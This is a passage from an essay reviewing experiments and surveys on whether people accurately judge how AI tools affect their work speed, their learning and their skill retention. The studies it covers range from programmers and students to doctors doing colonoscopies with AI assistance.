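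METR doubts the size of these figures. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that staff knew about the 2025 result and corrected their estimates towards the truth, but they may have corrected too far, or do work that AI helps with less. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

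The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence of what the tools are worth, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries. But the result is consistent with the refusals in the experiment, where some people also seemed willing to lose money rather than work without AI.

Surveys disagree about whether the savings are growing. METR's respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. But in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The two surveys asked different people different questions. Atlassian's respondents may also have become more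 realistic, or may have started to count the hours they spend correcting AI output, but it is impossible to tell which explanation is right without timing people's work.

Records that firms already keep are a better check, because nobody has to volunteer to give up AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They compared changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose, both with assistants that help a programmer and with agents that work more independently. The amount of finished software also rose, but by less than the gain in coding would suggest. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code, sent more of it back for revision and wrote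 more comments on it.

A programmer at one of these firms could therefore be right that AI speeds up her coding but wrong that it speeds up the work overall. Some of the extra work falls on the colleague who reviews her code, and she may never see it. But the figures are for whole firms, so they cannot show whether any one person's estimate is accurate. The same is true of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, AP (2026) reported, found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

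### Seconds saved on small tasks

Many people use AI for tasks much smaller than two hours of programming. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies of such uses with 2,691 participants. The 24 tasks each took less than five minutes, and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

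In the first study, people worked through four tasks with the chatbot available as an option below the answer box. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group who only read the tasks chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider on the easier versions, at 38% against 20%. For five tasks, including the sum, an average of 2.3% of the reading group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people doing those tasks used it.

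Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But they asked the reading group how they would *prefer* to complete the task, so the 33% reflects what people wanted more than what they expected to do. They also asked before anyone had access to a chatbot, and some of those who later used it were only curious or checking an answer they already had. If the preferences were sincere, the finding suggests that people rely on AI more often than they would choose to when they think about it in advance.

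The second study compared expected with actual savings. In it, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need. Another 1,001 people did the tasks and were randomly assigned to either use AI or work without it. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and they rated their effort afterwards on a seven-point scale.

| | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
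| **Time alone** | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| **Time with AI** | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| **Time saved** | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| **Effort alone** | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| **Effort with AI** | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues define two illusions, each as an inequality. Let *t* be the average time a task takes and *E* the average effort, with the subscript H for a human working alone and A for one working with AI. A hat marks a prediction. The *speedup illusion* occurs when the time people expect AI to save is greater than the time it does save:

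t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

With the figures in the table, 55.7 is greater than 7.5. The *offloading illusion* is the same statement about effort:

Ê_H − Ê_A > E_H − E_A

Here 0.90 is greater than 0.62.

People predicted well how long they would take without AI, but thought that using AI would take half as long as it did. They judged the effort of using AI correctly, but overestimated the effort of working alone. The 7.5 seconds that AI saved were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and on the easier tasks AI made people ten seconds slower. People using AI spent nearly all their time writing the prompt (48.7 seconds) and dealing with the reply (37.6 seconds). A more capable model would not reduce that time much, although an assistant that needed no typing might.

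Most of the people who made the predictions did not do the tasks, although 307 took part in both samples. Yu and colleagues separated the two groups so that making a prediction would not affect how anyone behaved. The study is therefore a good test of whether the average prediction is right, but it cannot show that any individual was mistaken, or whether the people who expected the largest savings were the ones who got them.

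The third study tested whether experience corrects the error. Some of its 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, and others did two alone. All of them then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Practice with AI also made their beliefs less accurate. They were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although people who used AI on them took about seven seconds longer.

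This last result is modest, because participants as a whole still agreed that working alone was faster, and those who had started with AI just agreed less. The researchers measured the belief as agreement on a seven-point scale, so they could not say how many seconds the error grew by. They also measured it within minutes. People might learn more from a year of use, though METR's developers had learned very little from weeks of work.

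### Better answers and inflated scores

Many users would say that AI improves their work as well as speeding it up. To check this, researchers need tasks with right answers. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) used 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, since published in *Computers in Human Behavior*.

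In the first study, 246 people worked on the problems with ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once per problem. On average, they got 12.98 right and thought they had got 16.50. AI probably did help, since an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same problems. The participants believed they would have got 11.61 right alone, so they credited the AI with a gain of about 4.9 problems, while the comparison with the earlier sample suggests about 3.5.

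Part of the problem was that participants overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would get nearly 18 right on its own, but it averaged 13.65, slightly better than the people using it. 59% described mostly pasting in the question and trusting the reply.

The second study, with 452 people, had its own group working without AI and promised participants a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately. The AI group scored 13.31 and guessed 17.13. The group without AI scored 9.71 and guessed 13.62. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

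In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by about as many points as people with AI, so the results don't establish that AI makes people overconfident. The AI group did have less room to overestimate, since no one could guess above 20. The groups' guesses differed by about 3.5 points and their scores by 3.6, so the guesses reflected both the direction and the approximate size of AI's benefit, even though each group overestimated its own score. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that people judge themselves by how good the output looks, so their self-knowledge gets worse, or at least fails to improve, as the output gets better. The study fits only the weaker claim, that self-knowledge fails to improve.

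In the first study, participants' guesses about their own scores correlated only weakly with their actual scores, at 0.32, which is close to what psychologists find without AI. Participants who said they understood the technology well tended to overestimate themselves slightly more. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. If we compared one of a participant's right answers with one of their wrong ones, the right answer would have the higher confidence rating only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

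A user who says AI improves their answers may well be right, but has much less reason to believe those answers are good enough to leave unchecked. The analyst is likely to believe both, and getting better answers can easily make it feel safe not to check them.

### Approval that rests on efficiency

If the analyst approves of her reliance because it saves her time, her approval rests on a kind of belief that people in these studies often got wrong. Her impression should therefore be given little weight until someone has timed her work. She may still be right. An error of forty percentage points made a loss look like a gain in 2025 because the true effect was fairly small. If the assistant now finishes in two hours what would take her twenty, she can misjudge the saving badly and still be right that it is large. Her belief is most doubtful for small everyday tasks, where the true saving is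 close to zero and a modest error can make a loss look like a saving.

An error matters more when more of her approval depends on it. She may also have overlooked some downsides, such as the time a colleague spends on reviews, or what she would have learned by doing the work without the assistant.

None of this counts against a preference for less effort. Someone who gladly takes 119 minutes instead of 100 because the work is less tiring is mistaken about time only if she also thinks she was quicker. Yu and colleagues found some evidence that using AI does take less effort. People randomly assigned to use it reported less effort, by about two thirds of the amount that others had predicted. In their other two studies, people who *chose* AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, but people may choose AI when they are finding a task hard, so the result from random assignment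 is the better guide.

People can also be wrong about whether AI makes their work easier, especially if they have forgotten how manageable it was without help. Effort is harder to check than time because the only direct evidence of it is what people say. For a few weeks, the analyst could use the assistant on some days and not on others, and rate how tired she is at the end of each day. Her ratings would still be self-reports, but like the developers' logs, they would describe a day she had just had, so she would not need to imagine a different one.

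## Can people tell when AI help has kept them from learning?

Suppose the insurance company switches to a new programming language, and the analyst learns it with the assistant's help. Her scripts run from the first morning, and by Friday she feels she is learning the language. But working scripts could give her that feeling even if she had learned little. To judge whether the assistant helped her learn, she would need to know what she can now do alone and what she could have done alone if she had spent the week learning without it.

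Researchers can find out whether AI help has kept groups of people from learning, and whether those people can tell, by having some practise with AI and others without it. They then test everyone without AI and ask them how much they think they learned.

### Programmers who learned less and said so

Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that lets a program handle several jobs at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half of the participants had access to a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read code and find errors in it.

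The AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%.) The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them themselves. On average, the AI group learned less without finishing significantly faster.

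The participants also rated their own learning on a seven-point scale, and the group without AI gave higher ratings, consistent with its higher scores. Enjoyment would have been a worse guide to learning, because both groups reported a lot of it. The participants seem to have distinguished learning from enjoyment, which learners in older research often failed to do.

Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and the groups were small. The participants also filled in the survey after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed. Some in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. They might have been more satisfied before the quiz.

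Their instructions were to finish as fast as they could, for a flat fee of $150, so handing the work to the assistant was a reasonable response. Given their regret, at least some of them evidently wanted to understand Trio anyway, and on reflection did not endorse how they had used the AI.

### Pupils who did worse and may not have noticed

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutors with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

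The classes differed only in how they practised. One group had just their textbook and notes. A second had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and withhold the solution. Teachers also wrote out the correct answers and common mistakes, which were included in its instructions.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues, describes a short survey after each exam. Pupils reported how much they thought they had learned from the whole session and how well they thought they had done in the exam. The table compares both AI groups with the pupils who had no AI. Scores are in points out of 100, and beliefs are in units roughly equal to standard deviations.

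| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice score, with help** | +13.7 | +36.1 |
| **Exam score, without help** | −5.4 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| **Belief about learning** | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| **Belief about exam performance** | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.13 |

Pupils without AI averaged 28 points in practice and 32 in the exam. Relative to these averages, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Yet pupils who used it did not report learning significantly less or doing significantly worse than pupils without AI.

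The survey doesn't establish that these pupils felt they had learned just as much as their peers, though PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* makes that claim. The estimate for perceived learning is slightly negative, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to +0.08. The pupils' scores fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, so their sense of having learned could have fallen just as much, or not at all. The survey question also covered the whole session, including the teacher's part, which was the same for everyone.

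Pupils with GPT Tutor made the clearer mistake. They thought they had done slightly better in the exam than pupils without AI thought they had, but the two groups' scores were practically the same. The tutor therefore inflated pupils' view of their performance without measurably harming their learning.

Pupils in both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help, over two minutes more with GPT Base and nearly four more with GPT Tutor. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils may overvalue this help. But it would probably have raised their exam marks, as it did in the practice sessions, so pupils could want it for that reason even if they judged correctly how much it had taught them.

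### Students who learned more

AI does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. About two thirds of the students allowed to use it did, nearly all with ChatGPT. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

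Students without AI access got 56.3% of the questions right on the first test, and students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the lead was still 5.1 points. The AI group's unaided essays also scored 0.41 points out of ten higher for both style and relevance to the question, although the rise in overall quality was not statistically significant. Students with AI enjoyed the task more, rating it about 5.9 out of ten compared with 5.2.

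Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a third of the difference. Cheating is less likely to explain the better essays a week later.

Contractor and Reyes asked students to judge their own learning in two ways, with very different results. Before the first test, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. In the group without AI, the average rating had risen from 1.6 to 4.8, and AI access changed this by only 0.02 points. A week later the difference was 0.18 points, still not significant. A researcher with only these ratings would have concluded that AI made no difference to learning.

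After the final test, students estimated how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Those with AI access believed it had added 3.8 percentage points to their score, close to the measured 5.1. Those without it believed it would have added 25.2 points, about five times the measured effect. Both groups guessed that they had scored about 37%, when the true average was 51%. The students with AI therefore greatly misjudged their score but were nearly right about the difference AI had made, as were the people solving law school admission problems with ChatGPT.

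Contractor and Reyes conclude that students judge the size of AI's benefit accurately only once they have used it. This is the best evidence that people can judge how AI affects their learning, but the close match between the students' estimates and the measured benefit may be partly luck. The measured benefit is uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.6 points. The AI group also believed that AI had added 10.6 points to other students' scores. Those other students were mostly members of the same group, so the group's average estimates of the benefit to themselves and to others can't both be right.

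An accurate average could also hide a lot of individual error. The test had ten questions, so students' estimates could average 3.8 points if about four in ten credited AI with one extra right answer and the rest with none. Somewhat reassuringly, the kinds of students who gained most also believed they had gained most.

### Why practising with AI is a poor guide

People who practise with AI may judge their learning by how well the practice went. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how far this would mislead them. They had 124 adults solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in order by following five rules. Participants first worked alone, then had a 20-minute period in which two of the three groups could click a button for help from a simulated AI that was always right, and finally worked alone again. Each click revealed where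 one object belonged and slightly reduced the person's bonus.

Wu and colleagues predicted people's speed in the last period from their speed in the middle period, measuring both in correctly placed objects per minute. On average, the prediction was 0.22 too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for those who had not. Those who had asked for help averaged 3.42 objects a minute in the last period, so the prediction from their assisted speed was about 6% higher than the speed they reached alone.

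That is a modest error, and people had chosen whether to click. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is fairer but less conclusive. People with the cheapest help improved by 1.32 objects a minute over the experiment, compared with 1.95 for people with no help. This difference was significant only under a lenient statistical test. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had the cheapest help were slower.

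Wu and colleagues based these predictions on people's performance, not on what people believed about themselves. They found that assisted practice is a misleading sign of skill, but people might know this and allow for it. The Turkish pupils may have partly done this. If they had judged themselves by practice alone, those with GPT Base would have expected better exam results than pupils without AI, but they didn't. Pupils with GPT Tutor, whose practice scores had more than doubled, did expect better results, so perhaps they made some allowance for the help, but too little.

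### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

What people ask the AI for may matter more than whether they use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?" After about ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and they had three more problems to solve. Others did all the problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

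| | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first experiment** | 57% after AI, 74% after no AI | 20% and 11% |
| **Fractions, second experiment** | 71% after AI, 77% after no AI | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| **Reading comprehension** | 76% after AI, 89% after no AI | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so more weak solvers stayed in that group. In the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It is also hard to read skipping as a loss of persistence, because people received the same pay whether they tried or not.

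At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants who had AI how they had used it. Of them, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, 27% said they used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they didn't use it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and the group that never had AI solved 77%. The losses were concentrated among people who used AI mainly to get answers.

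Shen and Tamkin found something similar when they watched recordings of the programmers' screens. They sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had the AI write all the code** | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| **Began with questions, then handed over the coding** | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| **Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code** | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
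| **Had the AI write code, then asked about it** | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

Each row has only two to seven people, so the individual percentages mean little. The 86%, for example, comes from two people. The split between the first three rows and the last three is more believable because it fits the other studies. It also suggests that talking to the AI a lot is not enough to learn. People who kept asking it to fix their code sent 5 to 15 messages, took the longest and scored lowest.

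Contractor and Reyes had a language model classify students' chat logs. About half the AI users worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote much better essays while they had AI (by 0.54 standard deviations), but this advantage had vanished a week later. Students who had asked for explanations gained little on the first essay. A week later they seemed to do better on both the essay and the test, although neither result was statistically significant.

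In all three studies people chose how to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who asks for explanations, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, the 37 people who had AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the group without AI. Both groups had practised without help, so the AI can hardly have caused the difference. People who choose not to use an available assistant are probably more able or more determined to begin with. They scored about the same as everyone else on the screening problems, but there were only three and they were easy.

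The Turkish experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect, because pupils were randomly assigned a chatbot that gave away solutions. The loss on the exam disappeared with GPT Tutor, which withheld them. The two chatbots also differed in accuracy, since GPT Base got the problems right only 51% of the time. But pupils did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when GPT Base's reasoning on the matching practice problem was often wrong. They probably would have if they had studied and believed its solution. Pupils' most common opening message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that most pupils were copying.

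### Do people know how they used the AI?

If asking for answers is what harms learning, users could protect themselves by paying attention to what they ask AI for, without needing to judge how much they had learned. Many already know that AI's effect on learning depends on how they use it. When Contractor and Reyes asked students about this effect in college, 54% of the answers they analysed made that point.

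People's accounts of their own AI use also seem fairly accurate soon afterwards. Liu and colleagues checked the chat logs of the 37 people who said they had not used the AI, and 31 of them had sent it no messages. But this is an easy question, since most people can remember whether they used a chatbot ten minutes ago. It is harder to say whether one mainly wanted answers or hints, and Liu and colleagues report no similar check on that. Most people in the puzzle experiment also described their use correctly, and Wu and colleagues excluded 8 of 150 because their descriptions disagreed with the logs.

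Students' reports matched the logs less well when Contractor and Reyes asked about specific uses a week later. The logs contained more drafting and editing than students reported, and they infer that students underreport having AI write for them. Embarrassment could be the reason, but forgetting may be enough to explain it, because students also underreported respectable uses. For example, 46% said they had asked the AI to explain concepts, compared with 57% in the logs.

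### When to believe people about their own learning

These experiments don't support a general claim that users cannot judge their learning. The programmers' ratings were in the right direction. Students who had used AI estimated its benefit well on average, but students who had only imagined using it were far off. Pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they had not, and the undergraduates' ratings of their knowledge did not reflect a real gain.

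Some of the failures are to be expected, because people's ratings of their own learning usually correlate with it at only about 0.3. If ratings respond to learning that weakly, the pupils' loss of 0.2 standard deviations with GPT Base would lower their average rating by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for even that large survey to detect reliably. The undergraduates' gain of 0.27 would raise theirs by about 0.08. Such ratings are therefore nearly useless for detecting effects of this size.

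The programmers lost much more, so they had more to notice. They were also experienced adults who probably knew what it is like to understand a software library properly, and they had just taken a quiz on the one they had used. The quiz can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish pupils also answered after an exam, and older research found that people judge their own learning about as accurately before a test as after it. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most.

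The wording of the question also matters. A student asked "How much did you learn?" may think only of how little she knew an hour ago, and report good progress even if she would have learned more another way. Contractor and Reyes got much more informative answers when they asked students to estimate their scores with and without AI, but only from students who had used AI, and only after a test without it. Those answers were informative about the group, and none of these experiments shows that one person's estimate deserves much trust.

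The analyst's feeling on Friday is therefore weak evidence of how much of the new language she has learned. Her memory of the week is probably more useful. She has reason to suspect she learned less than she feels she did if she mostly pasted in the assistant's code, and reason to be more hopeful if she mostly asked why the code worked. She could also close the assistant and try to write a script. If she can't, she can no longer cite learning the language as a reason to approve of the arrangement.

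## Do people notice when a skill fades?

The analyst could write most of her own scripts when she began leaving them to the assistant a year ago, and she believes she still could. The experiments on learning can't test this belief, because most of them involved unfamiliar material and ended within a couple of hours. Testing it would require having her write scripts without the assistant now and comparing the results with what she could do a year ago.

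### Why a loss can stay hidden

A test taken straight after practice measures what a person has just learned, but it cannot show how much of this will last, because forgetting has barely begun. Suppose two recruits both score 80% at the end of a week's training, one with the assistant and the other without it. Six weeks later, the recruit who trained with the assistant scores 50% and the other scores 65%.

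An immediate test can make the worse method look better. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for ways of studying that slow people down at first but help them remember, such as testing oneself from memory or spreading practice over several days. A recruit who studies this way may do worse on Friday but better six weeks later. An assistant that explains everything at once may remove these difficulties.

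Someone losing a skill she already had gets even less warning. The analyst's scripts would run just as well if she had forgotten half her Python, so she learns nothing about her own coding from seeing them run.

### Students tested after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to study with or without ChatGPT. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them back without saying why and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

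Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though similar numbers were missing from each group. Nobody checked whether the students in the other group avoided AI. Barcaui gave each student one topic but tested them on all the topics, so some questions probably covered material they had seen mainly in their classmates' presentations.

Part of the difference came from the students with ChatGPT studying less. They reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5. A student with other uses for the saved time might accept that exchange, but only if she knew about it.

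The study can't show that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, because there was no test at the end of the two weeks. Barcaui draws a steeper forgetting curve for them, but the curves assume that both groups started from 100%. The students with ChatGPT may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate as everyone else. A researcher needs an immediate test as well as a delayed one to distinguish weaker learning from faster forgetting.

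Barcaui did not record what the students thought they had learned or expected to remember. He suggests that an AI's fluent explanations give students a feeling of mastery, which he calls "borrowed competence", but offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also reported feeling less ownership of their essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. They showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who had practised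 unaided.

Critics have objected to the small sample and the analysis of the brain recordings. Only nine people switched from using ChatGPT to writing alone, and people who can't quote a text may still be able to write one. The ownership ratings do suggest that people noticed the essays were less their own, but that is much easier to notice than a gradual change in ability.

### A month of judging the news

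In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested the same 67 people in three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, and also asked them whether the AI had taught them anything. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

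Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points when participants had talked to the chatbot. This is not surprising, since Rani and colleagues had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, and participants who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The changes over the month are more informative:

| | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| **Alone, before using the chatbot** | −6.8 points (not significant) |
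| **With the chatbot, same items** | about −3 points |
| **Alone, new items after using the chatbot** | −15.3 points |

The middle figure follows from others in the paper. Participants' accuracy before using the chatbot was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the chatbot then raised it by 26.1 points instead of 22.4. Anyone who saw only the scores with AI would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

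The 15.3-point fall is the difference between the last round of the week 0 session and the last round of the week 4 session, not a decline within a session. The first round is a better test of whether the skill had faded, because participants had then gone two weeks without this chatbot. The fall in that round was smaller, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so participants may have lost a good deal of skill between sessions or none at all.

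Tiredness could have contributed to the larger fall, because by the last round participants had been through four conversations of up to nine exchanges each. Equal tiredness in every session would not produce a decline over the month, but participants may also have become more bored each time. People may also stop looking carefully for a while after being given the answers. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the decline, with some recovery between sessions. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the 8.5-point difference between the two falls could easily have arisen by chance.

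The decline in the last round came almost entirely from the fake items. Accuracy on the real items hardly changed, though it should have risen if participants had just become more inclined to answer "real". They seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones in that round, whatever the cause.

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no control group. People who judged the same items for a month without a chatbot might have got worse too, through boredom or because the later fakes were harder to spot. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would help explain the decline. They began with 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. Since they compared the same 67 people over time, these losses can't have produced the decline on their own, but the people who remained may not be typical.

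### The 27% who said the AI had taught them

Rani and colleagues write that 27% of participants reported better detection while their performance was declining, but the study does not show that these particular people got worse. If they did, they failed to notice the decline and believed they were improving.

The 27% are 18 of the 67 participants. In weeks 0 and 4, participants answered open questions about whether they felt the AI had taught them to identify true and false information, and about how they had been thinking. Two coders compared the answers from the two weeks and sorted everyone into five groups. The 18 "progressive learners" began sceptical of the AI and grew more confident in it. One of them complained in week 0 that the AI had not cited its sources. By week 4, this person said it had taught them to check a story against several credible outlets.

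The paper gives no separate accuracy figures for these 18 people. The decline is an average for the whole sample, so some of the 18 may have improved. Rani and colleagues say they have published their data, so other researchers could check, but the answer would be imprecise because 18 people judging four items each make only 72 judgements per round.

A participant could also be right that the AI had taught them something and still do badly on the test. For example, checking several outlets is sound advice, but according to the chatbot's instructions, users could not look anything up, so someone who had learned to rely on this method could not have used it.

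The groups are not clear-cut, since Rani and colleagues quote the same answers from one participant to illustrate both the people who became more sceptical of the AI and those who became dependent on it. In week 0 this participant hoped they were improving, and by week 4 they described themselves as "fairly passive" because the chatbot had checked the stories for them. Like many students, they noticed how they were using the AI, but people can notice that they have been passive without noticing that they have got worse.

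Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100, so the researchers could have run a better test by comparing confidence with accuracy in the unaided rounds. If confidence had held steady while accuracy fell, this would have been good evidence that people did not notice the decline. But the researchers analysed change over the month only for accuracy.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

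In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Clinics record the results anyway, so researchers can see how well doctors did before they had AI.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The system, which marks suspected growths on the screen, arrived in late 2021 and was then switched on some days and off on others. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after,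 they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with the system off, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* and quickly became a standard example of AI weakening a professional skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss only in this study.

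The study was observational, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

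The results with the system switched on give another reason for caution. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline in unaided detection, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They instead interpret the figures as a sign that using AI weakens doctors' unaided work, which would make AI look better than it is in trials that compare aided and unaided examinations.

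In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that something changed but question whether it was harmful. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may shift their attention, for example to examining more of the bowel's surface. The study gives this some support, since the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. But these were rare, so the study could easily have missed a change. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

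### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and there was almost no change after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Neither group had a statistically significant loss, though the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

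Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed from Poland's because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors, whose unaided detection fell, were still using it on other days. The decline could therefore be temporary, more like a lapse of attention than the loss of an ability.

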